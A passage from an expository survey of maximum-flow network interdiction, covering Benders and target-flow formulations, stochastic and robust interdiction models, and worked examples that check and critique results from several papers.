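In Network Two with a target of 6, the flow of 12 that sends 6 units on each of a and b gives the Benders constraint 6xₐ + 6x_b + 4x_c + 4x_d + 4xₑ ≥ 6. The corresponding target-flow constraint requires only that the plan remove at least one arc. With whole-number decisions, the Benders constraint is stricter here because it rules out removing one arc into t and nothing else. But neither family of constraints always gives the better linear relaxation.

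There are far too many of these constraints to list, so the algorithm adds them only when a proposed solution violates them. Finding a violated Benders constraint is easy because it is a minimum-cost flow problem, but finding a violated target-flow constraint is NP-hard when the proposed solution is fractional. The best version of the third program therefore searches only for violated Benders constraints, and each time it finds one, it checks whether the same flow also gives a violated target-flow constraint.

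| Method | Random networks solved, out of 300 | Grids and roads solved, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Benders constraints | 216 | Not reported |
| Both families | 225 | 41 |
| Compact program | 300 | 93 |

The compact program took less than two seconds on each of the 300 random networks, which had up to 300 nodes. A general solver for two-level problems did much worse than any of these methods. Bentoumi and colleagues report that it solved 28 of the 300 networks, although the rows of their results add up to 51.

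These results reverse Cormican's ranking, in which Benders decomposition was more than three times as fast as solving the integer program directly. Cormican fixed a budget and solved a new master problem in each round, whereas Bentoumi and colleagues fixed a target and added constraints within a single search. Still, better solvers are the most likely explanation for the reversal. Bentoumi and colleagues credit the compact program's speed mainly to the preprocessing and automatic constraints in recent versions of CPLEX, which Cormican did not have.

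They also show that the target and budget goals are the same problem with two sets of numbers exchanged. Every arc across the chosen cut either goes, at its removal cost, or stays, at its capacity. The budget goal limits the total removal cost and minimises the total capacity that stays. The target goal does the opposite. To solve a target problem with a program written for budgets, the planner therefore:

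1. gives each arc a capacity equal to its removal cost, and a removal cost equal to its capacity;
2. sets the budget to T and solves the budgeted problem;
3. finds a minimum cut in what remains, and removes the arcs of that cut from the original network.

For Network One with a target of 6, every arc in the exchanged network has capacity 1. The arcs out of s cost 10 and 5 to remove, and the arcs into t cost 4 each. A budget of 6 is enough to remove the arc that costs 5, and the minimum cut is then the other arc out of s. That arc has capacity 10 in the original network, where removing it costs 1 and leaves a flow of 5.

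Their nine-node example, with its target of 23, works the same way. The cheapest plan costs 6 and removes two of the four arcs in a cut of capacity 38. In the exchanged network, the interdictor spends 18 of a budget of 23 on the other two arcs, and the remaining flow is 6, which equals the cost of the original plan.

Wood showed that the problem is strongly NP-hard when all arcs have the same removal cost. The exchange also extends this result to the case where all arcs have the same capacity but removal costs differ.

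When every removal costs 1, the target goal measures how many arc failures a network can withstand. With a target of 10 in the nine-node example, the minimum-cost plan removes two arcs and leaves a flow of 7. Any single failure therefore leaves a flow of more than 10. Knowing this is useful to a telecommunications operator even if there is no attacker.

### The frontier when arcs can be partly damaged

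If the interdictor can reduce capacities gradually, the frontier becomes a continuous curve. *Bi-Objective Approach to Parametric Max-Flow Interdiction* (Wirschem, Bochkarev and Ruzika, presented at a conference in April 2026) studies a version in which each unit of lost capacity has a fixed cost and each arc has a limit on how much it can lose. The paper shows that the curve consists of straight segments and never rises, but in general it is neither convex nor concave, so returns may diminish in one part and increase in another.

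Network One already behaves this way if spending half an arc's removal cost removes half its capacity. For a budget of up to 0.5, the interdictor's best target is the cut into t, and the flow falls by 4 per unit of budget. Beyond 0.5, the cut out of s is the better target, and the flow falls by 10 per unit until the budget reaches 1, then by 5 per unit until the flow reaches zero at a budget of 2.

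A larger network can have many more such changes. When removals are all-or-nothing and costs are whole numbers, the frontier has at most one point for each whole-number budget. With partial damage, the number of segments can grow exponentially with the size of the network, even if every unit of capacity costs the same to remove. Wirschem and colleagues prove this with a network in which the source connects to n separate nodes, each of which connects to the sink. The limits on damage must cause this growth, because without them each unit of budget would reduce the minimum cut by one unit, and the curve would be a straight line down to zero.

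Prices alone can't trace the whole curve, for the same reason they miss a point on Network Two. Wirschem and colleagues outline an exact algorithm that keeps an upper and a lower bound on the entire curve and tightens both until they meet. They give no running times, and any method that lists every segment takes exponential time on networks like their example. They say the next step is to approximate the curve.

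## Planning when attacks can fail or capacities are random

The methods so far assume that every attack succeeds and that the interdictor knows every capacity. Stochastic interdiction replaces these assumptions with probabilities. The interdictor may know, for instance, that an air strike on a certain bridge works about half the time, or that a smuggling route can carry either 10 or 20 kilograms a month.

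### Who knows what, and when

Events happen in a fixed order.

1. The interdictor chooses a plan, knowing the network, the budget and the probabilities.
2. Chance decides which attacks succeed and what the capacities are.
3. The flow player sees the result and routes a maximum flow through what is left.

The interdictor gets no second attempt after step 2, so the flow player always acts on better information.

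Let Iₖ be 1 if an attack on arc k would succeed and 0 if it would fail, and let pₖ be the probability of success. Under plan x, arc k keeps a capacity of uₖ(1 − Iₖxₖ), and the resulting maximum flow is h(x, I). The interdictor chooses x to minimise the expected maximum flow, E[h(x, I)]. This is a two-stage stochastic program, because the interdictor chooses the plan before knowing which attacks will succeed, and the network's operator routes the flow afterwards.

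Suppose the interdictor can attack one arc in Network One. Attacks on the arc of capacity 10 succeed half the time, and attacks on the arcs into t always succeed. Attacking the arc of capacity 10 leaves a maximum flow of 5 or 12 with equal probability, an average of 8.5. Attacking an arc into t always leaves 8, so it is now the better choice. If an attack on the arc of capacity 10 succeeds with probability p, it leaves 12 − 7p on average, which is below 8 only if p is more than 4/7, or about 57 percent.

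If every attack had the same chance of success, the best single target would stay the same, because the expected reduction in flow would shrink in the same proportion for every arc. With two attacks, the best plan can change. In Network Two with the capacities of the arcs out of s raised from 8 to 9, removing both of these arcs is best if attacks never fail, since it stops all flow. If each attack succeeds independently with probability p, this plan leaves an average flow of 12 − 6p − 6p², while attacking two arcs into t leaves 12 − 8p. The second plan is better when p is below one third, because much of the first plan's value depends on both attacks succeeding, which is unlikely when p is small.

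### Why average capacities give the wrong answer

Putting average capacities into the ordinary model can overestimate the average flow. In the Network One example, an attack that works half the time leaves the large arc with an average capacity of 5. The cut out of s then has capacity 10 and the cut into t has capacity 12, so the model gives a flow of 10, while the true average is 8.5.

The error always goes in this direction, by Jensen's inequality. For a concave function, such as one with diminishing returns, the average of its values is never more than its value at the average. The maximum flow is a concave function of the arc capacities because it equals the smallest cut capacity, and each cut capacity is a sum of arc capacities.

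In the example, the cut out of s has capacity 5 if the attack succeeds and 15 if it fails. If it fails, the flow player can still send at most 12, because of the other cut, but the averaged model counts all 15. The model is exact only when the same cut is smallest in every outcome.

The averaged model can lead to the wrong plan as well as the wrong number. If the attack on the large arc succeeds 60 percent of the time, it leaves 7.8 units of flow on average, which is better than the 8 units that are certain to remain after an attack on an arc into t. The averaged model predicts 9 units for the large arc, so a planner who relies on it would choose an arc into t. The same mistake happens for any success probability between 57 and 70 percent.

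The error may be small in practice. On a grid of 100 nodes with a 50 percent success rate and a budget for three attacks, Cormican found an averaged flow of 165 and a true expected flow of 162.5. For six attacks, he reports 180 and 130 and concludes that the error grows with the budget. The 180 is probably a mistake, because six attacks should not leave more flow than three in the same model.

### A lower bound and an upper bound

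Cormican, Morton and Wood use this error in *Stochastic network interdiction*. They compare two forms of the flow player's problem: one in which a successful attack removes the arc's capacity, and the penalised form, in which flow on the arc incurs a penalty. The two forms give the same result for complete removals but different results when the success probabilities pₖ replace the outcomes Iₖ.

- **Reduced capacities give an upper bound.** This is the averaged model above.
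- **Penalties give a lower bound.** For any fixed flow, the payoff changes in a straight line as the penalties change. The flow player takes the largest of these payoffs, which makes the result a convex function, and Jensen's inequality then runs the other way.

Suppose the interdictor attacks both arcs of capacity 8 in Network Two, and each attack independently succeeds half the time. No flow remains if both succeed, 8 units remain if one does, and 12 remain if neither does, so the true average is ¼ × 0 + ½ × 8 + ¼ × 12 = 7. Replacing the random outcomes with their averages treats each arc as half removed. Reducing the capacities then gives 8 again, which is an upper bound on the true average, and using penalties gives 6, which is a lower bound.

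Splitting the outcomes into groups, or cells, tightens the bounds. The interdictor computes both bounds within each cell and then averages them by probability.

| Cells | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes together | 6 | 8 |
| First attack succeeds; first attack fails | 7 | 8 |
| As above, with the second cell split by the second attack | 7 | 7 |

If the first attack succeeds, both forms give 4, so this cell needs no further splitting. If the first attack fails, the penalised form gives 10 and the reduced-capacity form gives 12. Splitting this second cell removes the difference, so the bounds meet with three cells instead of four outcomes.

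The full algorithm searches for the plan at the same time.

1. Put all outcomes in one cell.
2. Find the plan with the lowest penalised value, averaged over the cells. That value is a lower bound on the expected flow under every plan.
3. Compute the upper bound for this plan, and keep the best plan found so far.
4. Stop if the best upper bound is close enough to the lower bound. Otherwise, choose the cell that contributes most to the gap, split it according to whether one particular attack succeeds, and return to step 2.

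Cormican tested this on the same grid, which had 180 arcs, 84 of them open to attack. On a 1990s workstation, the algorithm took 8 rounds and 24 seconds with a budget for three attacks, and 31 rounds and just under 25 minutes with a budget for six. It closed the gap in both cases, although 84 attacks that can each succeed or fail have about 2 × 10²⁵ possible outcomes. Each plan differed by one arc from the plan that would be best if attacks never failed.

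### Random capacities as scenarios

When the capacities are uncertain, the planner can list a few scenarios, each with a probability. In one of Cormican's examples, three agencies disagree about how much cocaine moves by air from Jamaica to Nassau each month. The first estimates 10 kilograms, the second estimates 20, and the third believes smugglers do not use the route. A planner might give these estimates probabilities of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. The planner can also represent a route that may not exist as an arc whose capacity is zero in some scenarios.

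Wood's integer program extends directly to this case. Each scenario gets its own copy of the variables that describe the cut, all scenarios share the removal decisions xₖ, and the objective weights each scenario's remaining flow by its probability. Benders decomposition also applies, computing one maximum flow per scenario and averaging those flows to form a single new constraint on the plan. On a grid of 900 nodes with five scenarios and a budget for three attacks that are certain to succeed, the decomposition took about 3 minutes of solver time, while direct branch and bound had not finished after 47 minutes.

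Scenarios can also represent events with a shared cause. Suppose the interdictor attacks both arcs out of s in Network One, and each attack has a 50 percent chance of succeeding. If the attacks are independent, 6.75 units of flow remain on average. If both depend on whether the sky is clear, they succeed or fail together, and the average is 6. The individual probabilities are the same in both cases, so a planner who has only those probabilities cannot tell which average is right.

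### Sampling the outcomes

A few scenarios are not enough when dozens of attacks can fail independently. In *Reformulation and Sampling to Solve a Stochastic Network Interdiction Problem*, Janjarassuk and Linderoth (2006) use sample-average approximation, which draws a random sample of outcomes and finds the plan with the lowest average flow over that sample.

Each sampled outcome fixes in advance whether an attack on each arc would succeed, whatever the plan turns out to be. The arc constraint in Wood's program then becomes

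αᵢ − αⱼ + βₖ + Iₖxₖ ≥ 0,

with a separate copy for every outcome. If Iₖ = 0, attacking arc k uses up budget but does nothing to satisfy the constraint. The program grows in proportion to the sample. On Cormican's 100-node grid, 100 outcomes would need 28,000 variables for the cuts, plus the 84 removal decisions. Because only those decisions link the outcomes, Janjarassuk and Linderoth could decompose the program and solve the parts in parallel on a computational grid, a large pool of networked computers.

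The optimal value of the sampled problem is too low on average, because the optimiser tends to select plans that happened to do well in the sample. Network One shows the size of this effect in a choice between attacking the large arc, which works half the time and leaves a true average maximum flow of 8.5, and removing an arc into t with certainty, which leaves a maximum flow of 8.

| Outcomes in the sample | Average value of the sampled problem | Chance of choosing the worse plan |
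|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.50 | 50% |
| 10 | 7.76 | 38% |
| 100 | 7.99 | 7% |

With one outcome, the sampled problem's value is 5 if the risky attack succeeds and 8 if it fails, so it averages 6.5. With 10 outcomes, six or more successes make the attack look better than it is.

This bias gives the planner a way to estimate the remaining error.

1. Solve the sampled problem several times with independent samples. The average of the optimal values estimates a lower bound on the true optimum.
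2. Take the most promising plan and compute its average flow over a large fresh sample. Since the plan is now fixed, this estimate has no bias.
3. Subtract the first number from the second. The difference estimates how far the plan could be from the optimum.

Both numbers have sampling errors, so the planner should add a margin. If the flow under a plan has standard deviation σ, the average over N fresh outcomes has a standard error of σ/√N. For the attack on the large arc, σ is 3.5, so 10,000 fresh outcomes give a 95 percent margin of about ±0.07 units. This step takes little computing time because it needs only maximum-flow computations.

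The estimated gap can be positive even when the plan is optimal. With 10 outcomes per sample, the estimated gap for the certain removal would be about 0.24, all from the bias in the first step. Larger samples reduce this bias.

Cell splitting gives bounds that hold with certainty, but it may need a great many cells when there are many attacks. Sampling can handle any number of uncertain arcs and any pattern of dependence among them, but its bounds hold only with high probability, and it can miss rare outcomes.

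### When success depends on the resources spent

An interdictor may be able to raise the chance of success by sending more aircraft. In Medal and Affar (2024), in *A Successive Refinement for Solving Stochastic Programs with Decision-Dependent Random Capacities*, an attack on arc k with ℓ units of resource succeeds with probability

ℓ / (ℓ + aₖ),

where aₖ measures how hard the arc is to destroy. If aₖ = 1, one unit gives a probability of 1/2, two give 2/3 and three give 3/4.

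In Network One, with aₖ = 1 on every arc and three units to allocate, the best plan sends two units against the arc of capacity 10 and one against the arc of capacity 5, which leaves 5.33 on average. Sending all three against the large arc leaves 6.75, and sending one against each arc into t leaves 6.

The probabilities now depend on the plan, so the problem is much harder to write as an integer program. The probability of each outcome is a product with one factor per arc, and every factor contains a decision. A solver can replace the products with extra variables and constraints, but the number of these grows very quickly. Medal and Affar adapt Cormican, Morton and Wood's cell splitting to avoid this growth. They start with averages and split the outcomes on one arc at a time, whenever the search finds a new best plan whose bounds are too far apart.

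They compared the method with a direct formulation that lists every outcome. The results below are for 5-by-5 grids of nodes with 90 arcs, at one combination of budget and resource levels. Each row of results covers five test networks.

| Arcs where an attack can fail | Direct formulation | Successive refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Very few | All 5 solved, 1 second | All 5 solved, 0.4 seconds |
| Several | None solved | All 5 solved, 79 seconds |
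| All that can be attacked | None solved | All 5 solved, about 92 minutes |

With a larger budget on 7-by-7 grids, and with every attack uncertain, refinement solved none of the five networks within two hours.

Some of the plans the paper reports for its "solved" problems may also not be optimal. The paper derives its lower bound for problems in which the second stage is a minimisation, but applies it to maximum flow, where averaging the capacities gives an upper bound. In the earlier example with a 60 percent success rate, the averaged model gives 9 for a plan that actually leaves 7.8. A search that treats 9 as a lower bound would choose the certain removal, which leaves 8, and never examine the better plan. The running times are still good evidence that refinement avoids listing most outcomes.

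A companion paper, *A Successive Refinement Algorithm for Tri-Level Stochastic Defender-Attacker Problems with Decision-Dependent Probability* (2024), adds a defender who hardens arcs before the attack. Whether an attack on an arc succeeds then depends on what both sides spend on that arc.

Tezcan and Maass, in *Multi-Stage Network Interdiction with Decision-Dependent Success*, also let an attack's chance of success depend on how many times the interdictor has already attacked that arc. The interdictor attacks over several periods and must choose the whole series of attacks at the start. This suits operations that take long preparation, but it rules out reacting to a failure.

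### Grouping outcomes that leave the same flow

Many outcomes differ only in ways that do not affect the flow. If attacks remove both arcs out of s in Network One, nothing can reach t, so the eight possible outcomes for the three arcs into t can share one entry. Tezcan and Maass build a tree of outcomes and stop branching as soon as the removed arcs disconnect the source from the sink, which loses no accuracy. They also offer a faster heuristic that stops at branches whose probability cannot exceed a chosen cutoff, but it may miss the best plan.

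*Scenario Aggregation using Binary Decision Diagrams for Stochastic Programs with Endogenous Uncertainty* (2017) extends this idea. A binary decision diagram is a branching chart of yes-or-no questions in which identical parts merge into one.

Suppose that the interdictor attacks all three arcs into t in Network One and wants the probability that at least 8 units still get through. This happens if no more than one attack succeeds. A full tree branches on all three attacks along every path, so it has seven branching points. In the diagram, a path ends after two attacks if both fail or both succeed, because the third attack can't change the result. If only one of the first two succeeds, the result depends on the third attack, whichever one it was. These two cases therefore share a branching point, and the diagram has four in total.

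The method builds one diagram for each possible flow value. Probability starts at the top of each diagram and splits at each question according to the chance of success. The share that reaches "yes" is the probability of that flow value or better. Linear constraints can describe this process even when the chances depend on the plan, so the result is an exact integer program.

| Test network | Attackable arcs | Possible outcomes | Different flow values | Questions and answers in all diagrams |
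|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 nodes, 67 arcs | 24 | 16.8 million | 10 | 207 |
| 37 nodes, 72 arcs | 22 | 4.2 million | 19 | 2,302 |

Building the diagrams took less than six seconds for either network. The diagrams depend only on the network and on which arcs the interdictor can attack, so a planner can change the budget or the success probabilities without rebuilding them. Although the programs were compact, they were harder for commercial solvers to solve than the researchers had expected, and the second network led to 22,867 constraints. The method also requires that attacks succeed or fail independently, and it works best when the flow can take only a few values, as it does when a network has a few standard sizes of pipe or cable.

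### Expected flow is not the only measure

The expected flow suits an interdictor who will repeat an operation many times and cares about the total flow. For a single operation, a small chance of a very large flow may matter more. Two common measures describe this risk.

- **Value-at-risk**, or flow-at-risk in this setting, is the smallest amount z that the flow exceeds with probability at most ε. At 95 percent confidence, ε is 0.05.
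- **Conditional value-at-risk** is the average flow over the worst share ε of outcomes.

Suppose the attack on the large arc in Network One succeeds with probability 0.7. It leaves a maximum flow of 5 units if it succeeds and 12 if it fails, while removing an arc into t is still certain to leave 8.

| Measure | Attack the arc of capacity 10 | Remove an arc into t | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
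| Expected flow | 7.1 | 8 | Attack the large arc |
| Flow-at-risk, 60% confidence | 5 | 8 | Attack the large arc |
| Flow-at-risk, 95% confidence | 12 | 8 | Remove an arc into t |
| Conditional value-at-risk, 60% confidence | 10.25 | 8 | Remove an arc into t |
| Chance that more than 6 units arrive | 30% | 100% | Attack the large arc |
| Chance that more than 10 units arrive | 30% | 0% | Remove an arc into t |

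The two risk measures differ at 60 percent confidence. Flow-at-risk does not account for the 30 percent chance of 12 units because that probability is below the permitted 40 percent. Conditional value-at-risk does, since the worst 40 percent of outcomes consists of that 30 percent and another 10 percent in which 5 units arrive.

*Stochastic maximum flow interdiction problems under heterogeneous risk preferences* (Song, Shen and Lei, 2018) uses conditional value-at-risk and allows for different attitudes to risk. The flow player's attitude has no effect in the basic stochastic model, because the flow player routes after all uncertainty is resolved, but it matters if the flow player must commit earlier.

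Suppose an attack on the large arc succeeds with probability one half, and smugglers must buy and dispatch their goods before they learn whether it worked. Each unit delivered earns them 3, and each unit lost costs them 2. Smugglers who maximise expected profit dispatch 12 units, of which 8.5 arrive on average. Smugglers who want the best guaranteed profit dispatch only the 5 units that are sure to arrive. If the interdictor instead removes an arc into t, which is certain to work, 8 units arrive in either case. The interdictor should therefore remove that arc against the first group and attack the large arc against the second.

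### Flow-at-risk with correlated capacities

Atamtürk, Deck and Jeon (2017), in *Successive Quadratic Upper-Bounding for Discrete Mean-Risk Minimization and Network Interdiction*, let attacks succeed for certain but make the capacities random. For any cut, they add up the mean capacities of the arcs that the plan leaves in it, and then add a margin for risk:

mean capacity + Ω × standard deviation.

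The interdictor chooses the plan and the cut that minimise this sum. If the capacities follow a normal distribution, Ω is 1.645 for 95 percent confidence. If the planner knows only the means, variances and correlations, Ω = √((1 − ε)/ε) protects against any distribution that fits them. At 95 percent confidence this is about 4.36, which makes the sum considerably larger.

The smallest example has two parallel arcs. The first has a capacity of exactly 1, and the second has a random capacity with mean 0.9 and standard deviation σ. An interdictor who can remove one arc and looks only at the means removes the first. Once Ωσ exceeds 0.1, removing the second is better, because the remaining arc can carry at most 1 unit.

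Correlation can also change the plan. In Network Two, the interdictor calculates that removing any one arc leaves a mean flow of 8. Suppose the capacity of each arc out of s has a standard deviation of 1.5, and the capacity of each arc into t has a standard deviation of 1. Removing an arc out of s leaves one arc in that cut, while removing an arc into t leaves two arcs in the cut at t.

| Arcs into t | Flow-at-risk after removing an arc out of s | Flow-at-risk after removing an arc into t |
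|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10.47 | 10.33 |
| Perfectly correlated | 10.47 | 11.29 |

If the capacities of the two surviving arcs into t vary independently, a high capacity on one often coincides with a low capacity on the other, but if the same weather affects both, they are high together and the margin has to be larger. A correlation of 0.125 is enough to make the arc out of s the better target.

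The model fixes one cut before the capacities are known, but the actual flow depends on whichever cut turns out to be smallest, so the model's result is an upper bound on the true flow-at-risk. For example, suppose two arcs are in series, and each independently has a capacity of 0 or 10 with equal probability. At 70 percent confidence, each cut alone has a value of 10. But 10 units get through only when both arcs have capacity 10, which happens with probability 25 percent, so the true flow-at-risk is 0.

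The square root in the standard deviation makes the integer program slow to solve. Atamtürk and colleagues get around it with the inequality

√V ≤ ½(V/t + t),

which holds for every t > 0 and is exact when t = √V. Here V is the variance of the capacity left in the cut. For a fixed t, the right-hand side is quadratic in the decisions, or linear if the capacities are uncorrelated. The algorithm solves this easier problem, adjusts t and repeats. It usually needs three to six rounds, but it may stop at a plan that is only locally best.

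On grids from 10 by 10 to 30 by 30 nodes, the plans were on average about 1 percent worse than the best known.

| Average time | Uncorrelated capacities | Correlated capacities |
|---|---|---|
| Successive approximation | 1 second | 7 seconds |
| Exact search with CPLEX | 1,408 seconds | 666 seconds |
| Exact search with extra constraints | 543 seconds | 179 seconds |

Some results were worse than the average, with a gap of nearly 6 percent in one group of five correlated networks. The test data are also odd, because each arc's mean and standard deviation are whole numbers chosen independently at random from 1 to 10. An arc can therefore have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10, in which case a normal distribution gives it a negative capacity 46 percent of the time.

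The speed makes it practical to draw a separate cost-flow frontier for each level of confidence. On a 15-by-15 grid with no interdiction, Atamtürk and colleagues find that the flow-at-risk at 95 percent confidence is more than twice the maximum flow computed from the mean capacities. Reducing it to equal that maximum flow takes about 40 percent of the budget that would stop all flow.

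## Planning when capacities are known only within ranges

An interdictor may not know enough to assign probabilities to capacities. An agency could be fairly confident that a river route carries between 50 and 150 kilograms of cocaine a month without knowing how likely each amount is. Robust optimisation uses only the ranges and selects the plan whose worst case is least bad. Chauhan chose it for drug interdiction because intelligence about traffickers' networks is sparse, and limits are easier to estimate than probabilities. He also treats removal costs as uncertain, since the effort needed to close a route depends on the weather and the number of guards travelling with the drugs.

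### From ranges to a budget of uncertainty

Let uₖ now be the nominal capacity of arc k, the planner's best estimate, and let ûₖ be the most by which the true capacity could exceed it. Similarly, let rₖ be the nominal removal cost and r̂ₖ its largest possible increase. The true values may also be lower than the estimates, but that only helps the interdictor, so the worst case does not depend on the lower ends of the ranges.

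The simplest robust method, which goes back to Soyster (1973), assumes every value is at its worst. The planner replaces uₖ with uₖ + ûₖ and rₖ with rₖ + r̂ₖ, then solves Wood's integer program. This is correct because extra capacity never reduces a maximum flow. More generally, *Robust Network Enhancement* (2026) notes that problems often stay manageable when each value varies independently within its own range, and that other kinds of uncertainty can be harder.

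Even with independent ranges, the problem can be computationally hard if the flow player has a different goal. Rada, Hladík and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum cost network flow with interval capacities*, study an operator who must deliver a fixed amount at the lowest cost. Lower capacities can raise that cost, but if they are too low, the operator cannot deliver the full amount. Finding the highest value this minimum cost can take while delivery remains possible is strongly NP-hard.

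Assuming that every arc has its highest capacity is easy but usually too pessimistic. If each of a network's 20 arcs independently has a 10 percent chance of being at its highest capacity, the chance that more than five are at their highest together is only about 1 percent. In *The price of robustness* (2004), Bertsimas and Sim therefore limit how many values can be at their worst at once, and they call this limit a budget of uncertainty. *Robust Combinatorial Optimization Problems Under Budgeted Interdiction Uncertainty* (2023) attributes the wide use of such limits to their simplicity. Chauhan sets two such limits, allowing at most Γ arcs to have their highest capacity and at most Π of the removals to have their highest cost.

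The problem is the ordinary one when Γ = Π = 0 and the all-worst-case one when both limits are as large as the number of arcs. Between these extremes, the choice of Γ can change the plan. Suppose each arc out of s in Network Two has capacity 8 but could have 11, each arc into t has capacity 4 but could have 6, and the interdictor can remove one arc.

| Γ | Worst-case flow after removing an arc out of s | Worst-case flow after removing an arc into t | Better removal |
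|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | Either |
| 1 | 11 | 10 | An arc into t |
| 2 or more | 11 | 12 | An arc out of s |

Removing an arc into t leaves two arcs in that cut, and the worst case there occurs only if both capacities increase at once. A planner who thinks this unlikely should remove an arc into t. But if the same dry season would improve both roads, Γ = 1, which allows for only one increase, is too optimistic, even if each increase is unlikely by itself.

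### A one-level model with two uncertainty budgets

Fix a plan and a cut. The most capacity that can remain in the cut is the nominal capacity of its surviving arcs plus the Γ largest of their possible increases. "The Γ largest" is not a linear expression, but a threshold θ turns it into one. For any θ ≥ 0, the sum of the Γ largest increases is at most

Γθ + the total by which individual increases exceed θ,

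and the two are equal if θ is the Γth largest increase. For example, with increases of 5, 3 and 1 and Γ = 2, the two largest add up to 8. A threshold of 3 gives 2 × 3 + 2 = 8, while a threshold of 4 gives 2 × 4 + 1 = 9. Minimising over θ therefore gives the right sum.

The same device works for the removal costs, with a threshold ζ. Adding both to Wood's program gives the model that Chauhan derives:

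minimise Σₖ uₖβₖ + Γθ + Σₖ μₖ
subject to αᵢ − αⱼ + βₖ + xₖ ≥ 0 for every arc k = (i, j),
μₖ + θ ≥ ûₖβₖ for every arc k,
Σₖ rₖxₖ + Πζ + Σₖ σₖ ≤ R,
σₖ + ζ ≥ r̂ₖxₖ for every arc k.

As before, αₛ = 0, αₜ = 1, and every αᵢ, βₖ and xₖ is 0 or 1. The new variables θ, ζ, μₖ and σₖ can take any nonnegative value. The variable μₖ is the part of arc k's capacity increase above the threshold θ, and σₖ is the part of its cost increase above ζ.

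In the Network Two example with Γ = 1, removing an arc into t leaves two arcs with βₖ = 1 and ûₖ = 2. The best threshold is 2, both μₖ are zero, and the objective is 8 + 2 = 10, as in the table.

Chauhan derives the program by writing the choice of which capacities to raise as a small maximisation problem and replacing it with its dual, whose variables are θ and μₖ. The program is about twice as large as Wood's. For the network of 1,000 nodes and 5,000 arcs, it has about 21,000 variables and 15,000 constraints, which is still modest for a solver.

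### Why the model gives only an upper bound

The model can overestimate the worst-case flow. Suppose two arcs in series each have capacity 10, and either could have capacity 15, but not both, so Γ = 1. The true worst-case flow is 10, because the flow has to cross both arcs and at least one of them always has capacity 10. The model gives 15 because it calculates the capacity of each cut separately, each time with the extra capacity on the arc that forms the cut.

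In reality the capacities take their values first, and the smallest cut then limits the flow. The true worst case for a given plan is

the maximum over capacities of the minimum over cuts,

whereas the model computes

the minimum over cuts of the maximum over capacities.

The second is never lower than the first, because it allows a different set of capacities for each cut.

Chauhan replaces the flow player's problem with its dual, a minimisation over cuts, and then mistakenly merges this with the interdictor's minimisation over plans. The merge is valid in Wood's program because the two minimisations are next to each other. Here the maximisation over capacities comes between them, so merging them moves the choice of cut ahead of the choice of capacities. The treatment of removal costs does not have this problem, because once the plan is fixed, its highest cost under the limit Π is a sum.

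Chauhan's 2019 thesis treats the one-level program as equivalent to the original problem. *Robust Maximum Flow Network Interdiction Considering Uncertainties in Arc Capacity* (Chauhan, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) correctly calls that program an upper bound.

The bound is exact if Γ is zero, if Γ is large enough to cover every arc, or if the network consists only of parallel arcs from s to t, which leaves only one cut. Otherwise the error can be arbitrarily large relative to the true value. If the two arcs in series normally have capacity 0, and either one but not both could open with capacity 10, the true worst case is 0 and the model reports 10. The bound does give the correct worst case for a planner who has to commit to a cut before learning the capacities. *Rapidly computing robust minimum capacity s‐t cuts* (2011) studies that kind of choice when each capacity lies in a known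 range.

An upper bound never understates the worst-case flow, but it can lead to the wrong plan. Suppose we add a third arc directly from s to t, with a capacity of exactly 13, and the interdictor can remove one arc. Removing the direct arc leaves a worst-case flow of 10, and removing either of the others leaves 13. The model's bound is 15 for the first plan and 13 for the second, so it selects the worse plan.

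A simple way to tighten the bound is to let the αᵢ and βₖ take fractional values and require only the xₖ to be whole numbers. In the series example, the middle node then gets the label ½ and both arcs have β = ½, so the objective is ½ × (10 + 10) + ½ × 5 = 12.5. By linear-programming duality, this is the exact worst case if the increases can be split between the arcs, so that each arc could gain half of its possible 5 units. If each increase happens in full or not at all, the fractional version still gives an upper bound, and never a looser one than Chauhan's. Whole-number cut variables also overstate the flow in Zhang and colleagues' computing networks. In the example with the direct arc, the fractional version values the two plans at 12.5 and 13, which leads to the right choice.

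Full and shared increases give the same worst case in many robust problems, so the difference between them is easy to miss. This is true of Bertsimas and Sim's approach, which addresses uncertain coefficients in a linear objective. Uncertain capacities, by contrast, are limits in the constraints, and the flow player can adapt to them once they are known. Minoux (2011), in *On 2-stage robust LP with RHS uncertainty*, puts maximum flow with uncertain capacities in this second category, together with problems such as project scheduling with uncertain task times.

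### How hard the exact worst case is

The exact worst case for a fixed plan can be computed efficiently by linear programming if capacity increases can be split among arcs, but computing it is NP-hard if each arc's capacity must increase fully or not at all. To see why, suppose the source connects to several depots, each of which can supply one unit to each customer on its own list, and every customer needs one unit. The arcs to the depots normally have no capacity, but up to Γ of them could open, each with enough capacity for its depot's whole list. The worst-case flow is then the largest number of customers that Γ depots can supply. Finding this number is the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard.

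Minoux (2009), in *On robust maximum flow with polyhedral uncertainty sets*, studied networks whose capacities can take any values that satisfy a continuous knapsack constraint, a single limit on a weighted sum. He proved that computing a robust maximum-flow value under this constraint is NP-hard on general networks but can be done in polynomial time on planar ones.

Chauhan's problem is strongly NP-hard because it includes the ordinary interdiction problem as the case where both uncertainty budgets are zero, and Wood had already shown that problem to be strongly NP-hard. Chauhan reaches the same conclusion by arguing that his problem must be at least as hard as Minoux's, but he also notes that the two worst cases are different, which undermines the argument. The worst case is low capacities for someone who wants to guarantee a flow and high capacities for an interdictor, and with shared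 increases the interdictor's version is the easy linear program just described.

### Three roads and the order of events

Chauhan introduces the budgets of uncertainty by adding ranges to his example of three separate roads, where the interdiction budget is 14.

| Road | Nominal capacity | Highest capacity | Nominal cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 150 | 5 | 8 |
| B | 120 | 130 | 6 | 7 |
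| C | 110 | 140 | 5 | 6 |

The interdictor can still close only two roads. Suppose at most one capacity and at most one cost are at their highest (Γ = Π = 1). Recalculating the three possible pairs gives these results.

| Roads closed | Highest cost | Flow at nominal capacities | Worst-case flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 12 | 100 | 150 |
| A and B | 14 | 110 | 140 |
| A and C | 13 | 120 | 130 |

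All three pairs fit the budget, so the robust choice is to close A and C, which leaves at most 130. This is also the all-worst-case plan, since closing A and C costs exactly 14 when both costs are at their highest.

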